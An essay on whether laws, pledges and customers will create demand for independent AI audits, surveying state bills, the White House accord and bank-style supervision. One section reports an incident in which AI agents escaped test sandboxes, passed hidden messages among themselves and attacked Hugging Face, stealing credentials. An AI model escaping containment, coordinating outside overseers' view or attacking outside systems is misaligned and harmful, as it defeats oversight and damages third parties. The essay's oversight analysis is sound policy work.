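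Avani Desai runs Schellman, a security assessment firm that sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in the question. Desai argues that the assurance profession has spent decades developing rules on competence, independence and quality control in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy, and that AI assessors should work under similar rules. If that is right, buyers who start asking for AI audits will not have to wait for a new profession to develop.

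AI companies also compete for staff, who may be harder to replace than customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. The same could happen with audits. But Amodei also proposes legislation on testing and auditing, so he evidently does not expect this pressure to be enough.

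People who expect private demand to grow can point to the card industry's standard and SOC 2, which both spread without a law requiring them. But no single customer has as much power over a frontier developer as the card networks had over shops. Groves and colleagues also note that demand for third-party AI assurance has lagged behind supply.

Timing is another difficulty. Kahn points out that in fields from nuclear power to food safety, standards and independent checks often came after a catastrophe or a near miss. Brundage hopes AI can have auditors in place before a crisis, which would make it an exception.

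### Only legal duties and liability will create enough demand

Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed expected regulation and market forces to matter most in making AI assurance a profession. Two of them thought that without regulation and liability, companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance. They wanted firm limits on what AI developers may do and a way for people to go to court when AI harms them.

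A legal duty to get audited would guarantee auditors some customers, because companies would have to buy audits even if they expected to learn nothing from them. If companies were instead liable for harm, each would decide for itself whether an audit would reduce what it had to pay, so demand would favor audits that prevent harm or hold up in court.

One interviewee, who works on certifying AI audits, wanted mandatory annual audits from 2027. Announcing them in 2025 would have given auditors two years to prepare. The interviewee's main point was that a company that expects a check every year knows what to do and does it before the auditor arrives.

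Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI risk organisation SaferAI, made a similar point in September 2026, just after OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents in which its models misbehaved. He approved of what the companies were doing but said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that "it's only based on their goodwill and I don't think that's sufficient." He was talking about public reporting, but his objection applies just as well to a company that invites an auditor in and can later ask them to leave.

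The reasoning behind this view is roughly:

1. When an AI system does serious harm, many of the victims will have no contract with its developer and no say in how it works.
2. A thorough audit costs money, can delay a release and may turn up something embarrassing, so a company that skips it gains on rivals that don't.
3. A company that relies on its own goodwill can change its mind when competition gets tougher.
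4. Companies will therefore buy enough assurance only if the law requires it or makes them pay for the harm they do.

The argument fails if developers already have enough to lose from a disaster. If customers left in large numbers after every serious incident, companies would pay for audits to avoid losing them. But the retailer that Hydari and colleagues studied saw no fall in sales after its data breach.

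In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investors' money will produce the worst possible outcomes. Regulation can help by changing which uses of a technology are profitable. Karpf is replying to Amodei and points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

AI companies have themselves asked for legal duties. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei used to support laws that required only transparency and decided in 2026 that these were no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he called for qualified third parties to test models for four dangers:

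- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

Testing would be mandatory, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. He compared this to the inspections aircraft must pass before they fly. Anthropic (2026) published a framework the same month that would require frontier developers to use external evaluators and disclose the results. A company that already pays for outside evaluation would gain if the law made its rivals pay too, so the proposal is some evidence that voluntary evaluation puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. A company might also propose such rules because it wanted requirements that small competitors couldn't afford to meet.

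The history of information security offers some support for relying on the law. Legal rules created demand for mainframe security add-ons, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later created demand for accounting firms' checks on computer systems. AI assurance may be following the same pattern. Two interviewees in *Going pro?* said the market was better developed in heavily regulated industries, and one of them said assessors were finding plenty of work in banks, healthcare and manufacturing.

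But the Orange Book did poorly despite government purchasing rules, and ISO/IEC 27001 did much better as a voluntary standard. Anyone who thinks AI assurance needs a law needs to explain why a new one would work more like Sarbanes-Oxley than like the Orange Book. Sarbanes-Oxley probably worked better partly because listed companies can't avoid their annual audit, while agencies could easily buy unrated products.

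A law can also create demand that only a few firms can meet. One interviewee read the auditing rules in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and wondered whether its drafters meant to hand the market to the Big Four accounting firms. The interviewee said that was "pretty much what's happened so far."

Governments may not pass such laws at all. Most of the interviewees doubted that anyone could rely on regulation while governments were moving away from it. In September 2026, Curi reported that the White House still preferred the industry to find ways to police itself.

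### Auditing will stay marginal or become a formality

Some people on both sides of the debate over regulation doubt that audits will achieve much. NetChoice (2026), a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise on the internet, testified against Illinois bill SB 315, which would make large frontier developers hire independent auditors every year from 2028.

The bill required auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. NetChoice replied that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models, that nobody licenses or certifies the auditors, and that the bill had no plan to change this. A company could face a penalty of up to $3 million for not buying an audit that meets these standards, even though nobody sells one.

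NetChoice also argued that auditors could not apply the bill's terms even if there were plenty of auditors. The bill would forbid a company to deploy a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but did not say whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be unreasonable, or a 0.01% chance. The bill also referred to AI acting with "no meaningful human oversight" without saying whether a human had to review every decision, every tenth decision, or just watch from a distance. Another part depended on whether an AI system had caused a child severe emotional distress, which varies from child to child. NetChoice said an audit against such terms "becomes theater". It asked Illinois to drop the audit requirement and suggested that the state could commission a study of whether the standards and auditors could exist.

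NetChoice was arguing against a mandate, but most of its reasoning also applies to voluntary audits. If nobody can say how much catastrophic risk is too much, an auditor hired by a worried investor faces the same problem as one hired to meet Illinois's requirements.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worries more about the public than about the cost to companies. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people." Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have covered too little to make much difference to what employers do. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the article, also wrote *Going pro?* with two others. That paper recommends ways to build up the profession. Despite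 their warning, she and her colleagues still see a use for outside assessment.

An audit could turn into a formality without anyone lying. Desai describes a developer that hires a firm and agrees a narrow scope with it. The firm tests what is inside the scope and issues a favourable report, which customers take as approval of the whole system. If the same firm also helped to design the controls it tested, readers have even less reason to trust the result.

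Desai sees an opening for this in the AI safety accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026, because it does not define who may carry out the assessments or what independence means. The six have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work, so one developer could meet it with a year-long investigation and another with a short review of its paperwork.

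The assessors have interests of their own. METR wrote of one OpenAI model that real validation "requires deep access to internal systems." *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the problem METR described is sixty years old. It argues that METR gets more access and a permanent job if the public thinks the problem is new and invisible from outside. That is a little unfair, since an old problem can still be hard to find from outside. But evaluators do deserve some suspicion when they argue that evaluators are needed. METR has also been more modest than the post suggests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its request that nobody consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because that work had only been informal pilots.

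In outline, the sceptics reason as follows:

1. An audit is useful only if its criteria are definite enough for two competent auditors to reach the same result.
2. Nobody can yet write such criteria for the AI risks that people worry about most.
3. A company that needs an audit report anyway will tend to choose a narrow scope and an agreeable assessor.
4. The report will then say little about those risks, so people will either stop paying for audits or go on buying them as a formality.

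The argument depends mostly on the claim about criteria. If a standards body could specify exactly what auditors of frontier developers must test, a company could no longer choose an easy scope, and customers could tell a serious report from a weak one. Better criteria would not stop an assessor from being lenient with a client it was afraid to lose, but they would make the leniency much easier to detect.

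The sceptics' best precedent is the Orange Book, because people argued for years over what its criteria meant. Some security definitions are still disputed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody has settled what counts as a reportable "critical" incident.

SOC 2 is harder for the sceptics to explain, because it gave security reports the common criteria that SAS 70 lacked. Financial auditors also routinely apply vague words such as "material", because their profession has built up guidance and examples over a long time. AI auditors might do the same, though accountants took nearly twenty years to get from SAS 70 to SOC 2.

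The sceptics also make two different predictions. One is that auditing will stay marginal, which would keep AI assurance a small business. The other is that auditing will become a formality, in which case the business could still grow very large. A company can pay for a certificate every year because its customers ask for one, even if the customers learn nothing from it. Judged only by the number of firms, jobs and certificates, AI assurance would then look very successful.

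### Public examiners should do the work, as in banking

In the United States, government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, with access to staff and internal systems. They can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its managers, and in the worst case they can close it. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, described these powers in a CNBC interview, which ifeng's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) reports in Chinese.

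This kind of work is called supervision, and it differs from regulation. In a speech, the OCC (2024), one of the federal agencies that supervise banks, quoted two historians who compare regulation to setting the rules of the road. Supervision means making sure people obey those rules, and it sometimes extends to good practice the rules don't cover. Much of it happens in private. According to the speech, supervisors have to be able to persuade as well as compel, and to look for future trouble as well as past mistakes.

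Suppose an examiner inside a frontier developer noticed that the company's system for monitoring its AI agents was missing some of what they did. The examiner could first tell the engineers, then go to the board if nothing happened, and then order the company to stop using the agents for certain tasks until it had fixed the monitoring. A private auditor who found the same fault could describe it in a report and perhaps refuse to sign a favourable opinion.

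Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues for giving governments this role in AI because it might best manage the risks while leaving room for innovation. A longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, starts from the puzzle that supervisors often do their job well even though governments give them wide discretion and the power to demand information, sometimes with little oversight. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on Wills's work and explains why the same people should watch a company all the time. It draws more on finance than on nuclear power, even though nuclear power seems more like AI as a source of catastrophe. It also accepts that the idea is very ambitious in the present political climate.

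Their case, together with Hill's, comes to this:

1. Frontier developers keep changing their models and methods, so whoever checks them has to be there all the time and see confidential information.
2. Nobody can write rules in advance for everything a checker might find, so the checker needs discretion.
3. Finding a danger helps only if someone can make the company deal with it.
4. Only a government can hold that power over a company that does not want to act.
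5. Public examiners should therefore do the most important part of the work.

This argument depends mostly on the power to compel, because private assessors could have everything else, and Amodei's plan for Anthropic gives them most of that. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei writes that the idea "has precedent in the banking industry".

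Hill thinks the precedent is missing its most important part, the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report, and she said she did not know what they were for without that power. If the company also chose the evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their findings, she thought the result would look a lot like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

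Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has evaluated unreleased models for several developers, agrees that evaluators have no veto. But he thinks they can force a company to make an informed decision before it releases a model. That could matter a good deal if the findings later became public, because a company that had ignored a written warning would find it hard to claim it hadn't known. Amodei also seems to want somebody to have the veto, since his June essay proposed giving a government agency the power to block models. Together, his two proposals would divide the bank examiner's job between private evaluators, who would examine the models, and the government, which would decide whether to block them.

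Public examination of companies that use AI, rather than build it, has already begun in one industry, banking. Quartz (2026) reports that American bank examiners now look at how banks use AI. They have no special rules for it and apply their existing ones on financial models, outside suppliers and consumer protection. Their questions include whether an AI tool has used data it was not authorised to see, and whether the bank could disentangle itself from a supplier whose system had been compromised. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks these existing tools are adequate.

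An examiner could ask the bank with the refund agent such questions, and the bank could answer only some of them. For the rest, it would want a report from the agent's seller, who would then have to hire an assessor. Public examiners might therefore create work for private assessors, at least when they examine deployers.

Bank supervisors have failed badly at times. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, notes that three of the four largest bank failures in US history, by assets at the time, happened in spring 2023. Hill concedes that supervisors have missed major failures and that critics often accuse them of getting too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, which favours large companies over new competitors. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats capture, in which the supervisor starts to serve the industry's interests, as the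 main problem.

The history of information security partly supports this view. The American government started security assurance, but its Orange Book evaluators were too slow to keep up with new products. AI evaluators could fall behind too. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a proposal under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if it missed a deadline. How well the rule worked would depend on the centre's staff and tools. An examiner with the power to stop a release could prevent a model from going out unevaluated, but would still need to understand the model.

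Others object to political control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* considers a middle option modelled on FINRA, a private body that American stockbrokers fund and that polices them under government oversight. FINRA can punish its members, so an AI version could have some of an examiner's power without being a government agency.

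### Six questions that divide them

The four views differ in what they expect from the future and in what they think a good audit requires. Most of the disagreement comes down to six questions:

1. Demand: will enough customers and investors refuse to deal with a company that has no audit? Brundage thinks they might. People who want legal duties think that too few will, and that pledges last only while they suit the companies.
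2. Liability: does the danger of a lawsuit make an audit worth its price? It matters to Brundage's argument about shareholders as well as to those who want victims to have their day in court. An audit could also hurt a company, by proving that it knew about a danger.
3. Insurance: can insurers judge AI risks well enough to demand useful audits? If they can't tell a careful company from a careless one, they have little reason to insist on more than a certificate.
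4. Measurement: can anyone write and test definite criteria for the most serious risks? NetChoice says that nobody has done so. Public examiners would have just as much trouble with this as private auditors, although they could act on their judgement without waiting for a standard.
5. Independence: will an assessor see enough and report it freely if the company is paying? Desai trusts disclosure, accreditation and outside review to make this possible. Hill doubts that an assessor whom the company can ignore is worth much.
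6. People: are there enough assessors who understand both AI models and auditing? Brundage would build teams from audit firms, penetration testers, safety non-profits and universities. A government agency would be trying to hire many of the same people, and so would the AI companies.

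## Will laws, pledges and customers create steady demand?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Brundage had hoped that auditors would be in place before AI's first crisis. Two weeks earlier, Illinois had enacted a law requiring audits, but the first isn't due until 2028.

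An incident like this can make a company hire an auditor once. For an industry to grow, companies have to keep paying for audits after news coverage ends, because a law requires it, because they have promised to, or because customers insist.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, environments cut off from the internet and from each other. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI, compiled a chronology from public information. About two months before the disclosure, models in training found a way onto the internet. From 12 May, agents in different sandboxes were leaving each other messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but didn't understand what it meant.

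On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate, got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Over one weekend they took more than 17,000 actions. They ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

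An auditor could have found some of these faults without a deep theory of AI, by asking whether the monitoring covered every test and who could decide to carry on after a warning. A SOC 2 auditor asks much the same about backups and security alerts. The incident therefore made a good case for audits, but the dates show that the audit laws of 2026 were mostly not a response to it.

| Date | Event |
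|---|---|
| September 2025 | California drops an audit rule from its frontier AI bill, SB 53 |
| May 2026 | Illinois's legislature passes SB 315, which requires annual audits |
| June 2026 | Two members of Congress publish a draft bill with audits twice a year |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| 9 September 2026 | California's governor signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on who may audit AI |
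| September 2026 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House |
| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI over the incident |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord |
| 7 December 2026 | California senators introduce bills for continuous outside oversight |

Illinois acted before the incident became public, and California's Senate had already passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentioned audit bills in Illinois and Michigan as early as November 2025.

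The incident did change what people asked for. In September a coalition of campaign groups cited the summer's events in a letter to Senate leaders demanding mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). The legislators who wrote the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois went further. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, they asked the companies to agree on a slower pace of development and let third parties verify that they kept to it.

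No legislature has yet responded to the incident by passing a new law that requires anyone to buy an audit. That could change, since less than five months have passed and legislatures usually take longer to act. So far, the incident looks a little like the Morris worm, which frightened people but created very few customers for security auditors.

### Why California kept dropping its audit rules

California has come close to requiring AI audits several times. Its 2024 frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have required them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower successor, SB 53, mainly asked developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding an annual audit of whether each large developer followed its own safety protocol. According to the committee's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the requirement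 would start only in 2030 so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" had time to grow.

The audit requirement lasted less than two months, and SB 53 became law without it. By September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed its removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The other changes raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

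Other bills went the same way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), written for a hearing on 1 July 2026, goes through the record:

| Bill | Who would have needed an audit | What had happened by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Audit dropped, bill became law |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Audit dropped, bill became law |
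| AB 1064 | Makers of companion chatbots for children | Audit in an earlier version, governor vetoed the bill |
| SB 503 | Developers of AI used in health care | Audit dropped, bill still pending |
| AB 1018 | Developers of systems that make important decisions about people | Audit still in the bill, bill still pending |

The committee's staff found a likely explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. The groups described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct or enough resources for complicated audits. The staff concluded that there was plenty of interest in audits but no framework for deciding who could do them and how.

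That is a fair objection, but it is also convenient for companies that would rather not be audited. SB 813 was meant to supply the missing framework, but the Chamber of Commerce opposed it too unless it was amended, arguing that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. If legislators won't require audits until there are auditors, and nobody trains as an auditor until there are clients, a voluntary market has to grow first. SB 53's delay until 2030 was meant to get round this problem.

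### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the law's rules on frontier AI frameworks. These frameworks set out how a developer will manage catastrophic risks. "Large" again means annual revenue above $500 million.

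The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs. Its report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the developer could improve
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have enough authority
- who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
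- the methods used and the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

This is a reasonable list, and closer to a SOC 2 report than to the one-page certificate a company gets for ISO/IEC 27001. But the developer decides how much of the report anyone else can read. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer sends the redacted report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, and publishes a redacted copy and a summary on its website. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

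The law gives no state body an explicit right to see the original. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that. So a court could presumably order the developer to hand it over in a lawsuit, though someone would first need a reason to sue.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that monitoring software will run during every internal test of a model's hacking skills. The auditor checks the past year's 40 tests and finds that the software wasn't running during two of them. The report has to describe this, give the company's explanation and recommend a fix. The company might then argue that attackers could exploit the details, and the public version would mention only a gap in monitoring. Officials in Illinois would know no more about it than any other visitor to the website.

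The penalties are small. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and a repeat up to $3 million, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers and far less for the biggest. A developer also can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, and losing access to the state would hurt more than a fine. Still, a big developer could easily afford the fine for skipping its audit, though it will more likely pay for the audit and try to keep it easy.

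The simplest way to do that is to promise less. ARI complained that SB 53 would let a company write a framework saying it does almost nothing about these risks, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. Illinois's framework rules are very similar, so companies may be able to do the same there. OpenAI's documents may be an example. According to Not For Private Gain, the company has had a Preparedness Framework for some time, and in May 2026 it published a second, narrower document to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Under the older document, OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and on tests of its safeguards, but under the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input". An auditor checking OpenAI against the newer document could find it fully compliant even if it had consulted no one. Common Criteria certificates for security products had the same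 weakness.

Even with these flaws, Illinois has created the first demand for frontier audits that should recur every year. But the market will be small. If ten companies met the threshold and each paid $5 million a year, both generous guesses, the total would be $50 million a year. That could support a few specialist firms, but it is only about a quarter of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year, on average, in its partnership with Accenture.

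### California and Virginia work on the auditors first

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that directly address the trade groups' objection. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that the state designates to check AI systems. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only auditors on the registry may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

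Neither law makes anyone buy an audit. A news article posted by the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the two laws the infrastructure for a voluntary review system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) records that an early version of the bill gave certified AI immunity from civil lawsuits. That was a much bigger incentive for companies than the one the state settled on.

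California's timetable doesn't fit well with Illinois's. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), California must certify its first verification organisations by 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins, and the registry can come a year later. Developers will therefore probably choose their first Illinois auditors before California has listed many organisations. If those auditors do well, their methods may become the default standard. Poor results would give California some useful evidence for writing its rules.

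OpenAI and Anthropic supported both Californian laws, as they had supported SB 315. Both would prefer a single federal standard and have an obvious interest in avoiding fifty different state ones. BSA, a software trade association, opposed the laws because national and international standards are still being developed and separate Californian standards could add to the confusion. *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, is closer to California's position. It treats SB 53 as an experiment in trusting companies to manage risks while checking what they say, and argues that the state needs stronger assessors for the checking to work.

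Virginia is still studying the idea. Its SB 384 tells state officials to study whether independent verification organisations would be feasible and what effect they would have, and HB 797 asks the state's technology commission to recommend a way to license them. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, expects a licensing bill to be before Virginia's legislators in early 2027. Connecticut has also begun to look at audits.

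The laws passed so far don't require any audits of frontier developers before 2028. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". That seems likely if Gluck means the year of audit bills.

A registry is also a strange way to start a market. America had accredited laboratories for the Common Criteria, but they lacked customers. California has made it easier for developers to find a competent auditor but hasn't given them a reason to look for one.

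### Congress could strengthen the duty or remove it

The most demanding proposal came from two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have large frontier developers hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. It differs from Illinois's law in a few ways that matter to an auditor:

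| | Illinois SB 315 | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Twice a year |
| Who can audit | Any independent, suitably experienced third party | Only organisations with a federal licence |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the law's framework rules | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate |
| What the government receives | A version the developer has redacted | The results of the audit |
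| What happens to bad auditors | Left to other law | The licensing body can suspend or revoke the licence |

The biggest difference is that the federal draft would require auditors to say whether a developer's promises are adequate, so a developer couldn't pass simply by keeping a weak one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditing organisations, read their results and refer suspected violations to the attorney general.

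In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would also require third-party audits. MLex reported in September that it had not advanced. The bill would override state laws that put "new substantive obligations" on developers in certain areas, including third-party auditing. If it passed, auditors might lose the customers one state's law brings them but gain customers from a national requirement. But Congress could also pass the override with a weaker audit requirement, as California weakened the one in SB 53. This is why the coalition's September letter asked Congress to set minimum rules and let states add to them.

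A cautious auditing firm would wait before hiring twenty people for frontier work, because Illinois's duty is a year away, it covers perhaps ten clients, and Congress may replace it with something better or worse.

### The White House accord

The quickest deadline is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September without any dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan lists:

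| Deadline | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring in its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

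An audit needs criteria, but here the auditor arrives a month before the criteria, which will be the company's own standards. Arriving early could be useful if the auditors help to show where the standards are too vague to test. However, an auditor who helps to write a client's standards and then audits against them has an independence problem.

Six of the most prominent AI companies hiring auditors within four weeks is a bigger burst of demand than any law has produced. The demand may not last, because nobody has said how long the contracts must run or what happens to a company that drops its auditor. Political support could also weaken. The administration had already promised a voluntary assessment scheme in a June executive order, but critics complain that it has kept the details private.

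The pledge could still matter a great deal if companies make a habit of keeping it. Once a listed company has told its shareholders about an outside safety auditor, dismissing the auditor looks bad. The card companies also began with voluntary arrangements, though they could stop a shop from taking cards if it ignored them.

### Auditors who never leave

California lawmakers returned to the subject on 7 December, the first day of their new session, when they introduced the Assure Act. The bill would place outside auditors in the big AI companies and let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. It is part of a package that also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns, according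 to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

McNerney is behind a measure, probably the Assure Act, for continuous oversight by outside evaluators, who would come from the system set up under an earlier law, presumably SB 813. If those are the right bills, McNerney's strategy is clearly to have the state approve some assessors first and then make developers use them, which would turn a voluntary scheme into a mandate before it had started.

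A second bill, from Senator Josh Becker and backed by Attorney General Rob Bonta, would require large developers to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety and how much for making their models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs and that the cost of the evaluation was still being worked out, according to San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

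The incident seems to have influenced both bills. OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other cases in which it lost control of models or they reached outside networks. Bonta's office sued the company in November, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its tests. An annual audit in January would not have helped against agents that started passing messages in May and attacked in July.

Continuous auditing would give auditors much steadier work than annual visits. If five companies each needed twelve verified reports a year, auditors would have sixty assignments, and a team stationed inside a company would have to be paid all year. But these bills are new, and the last two years give little reason to expect California's audit clauses to survive the session.

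### Europe relies mostly on self-assessment

The European Union's AI Act covers AI used in hiring, credit, education and a long list of products, but it lets most companies with such "high-risk" systems assess themselves, which limits the work it creates for outside assessors. It requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed one, such as many medical devices. Most of the work on those products will go to the laboratories and certifiers that already check them.

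The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, because the technical standards weren't ready. Any firm that had hired assessors for the original date would have had no clients for them.

Frontier developers come under separate rules. The act's code of practice commits its signatories to independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, but exempts them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. Evaluators are scarce, so signatories could end up relying on the second exemption.

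The EU has also appointed its own experts, a scientific panel of 60 that began work on 1 June 2026. If the panel thinks a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can issue a "qualified alert", which lets the Commission investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel is more like the bank examiners of the fourth view than an auditing firm. It can prompt an investigation but can't order a company to hire anyone, so it adds little demand to the private market unless developers begin commissioning audits to avoid an alert.

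### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has already tried making companies buy AI audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to choose among candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

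For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked through the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some will have used no such tool. Others may have used one that the law does not cover, since it applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. A company can say that its recruiters make the decisions and the software merely ranks the applicants. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that needs no audit from one that is ignoring the law.

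The city had the power to investigate but rarely used it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, three quarters of their calls were sent to the wrong place.

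So a mandate can fail to create demand if companies can claim that it doesn't cover them and nobody checks. Frontier developers will find it very hard to claim that about Illinois's law, because coverage depends on revenue and computing power, and everyone knows which developers qualify. A missing report would also be obvious to any journalist.

The bigger market, which serves the thousands of banks, hospitals and employers that use AI, is more exposed to weak laws and enforcement. A law like AB 1018, the Californian bill on important decisions about people, could have led many of their suppliers to hire auditors. But such laws have to define what counts as a decision, and they need an enforcer with enough staff to verify what companies report. Forecasts of thousands of jobs from audit mandates therefore depend on who will check compliance, and how often.

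### Do customers ask for AI audits?

There is much less evidence about buyers than about laws, and the best of it is fairly anecdotal, like the consulting firm that made a supplier get certified. DSIT's survey found that most British buyers of AI assurance wanted to protect their reputation, which suggests that they were thinking more about the public than about losing a contract. CIO Dive, a publication for technology managers, wrote only that companies "may seek out" independent testing. A few do, but SOC 2 became normal because large customers stopped signing contracts with suppliers that didn't have it.

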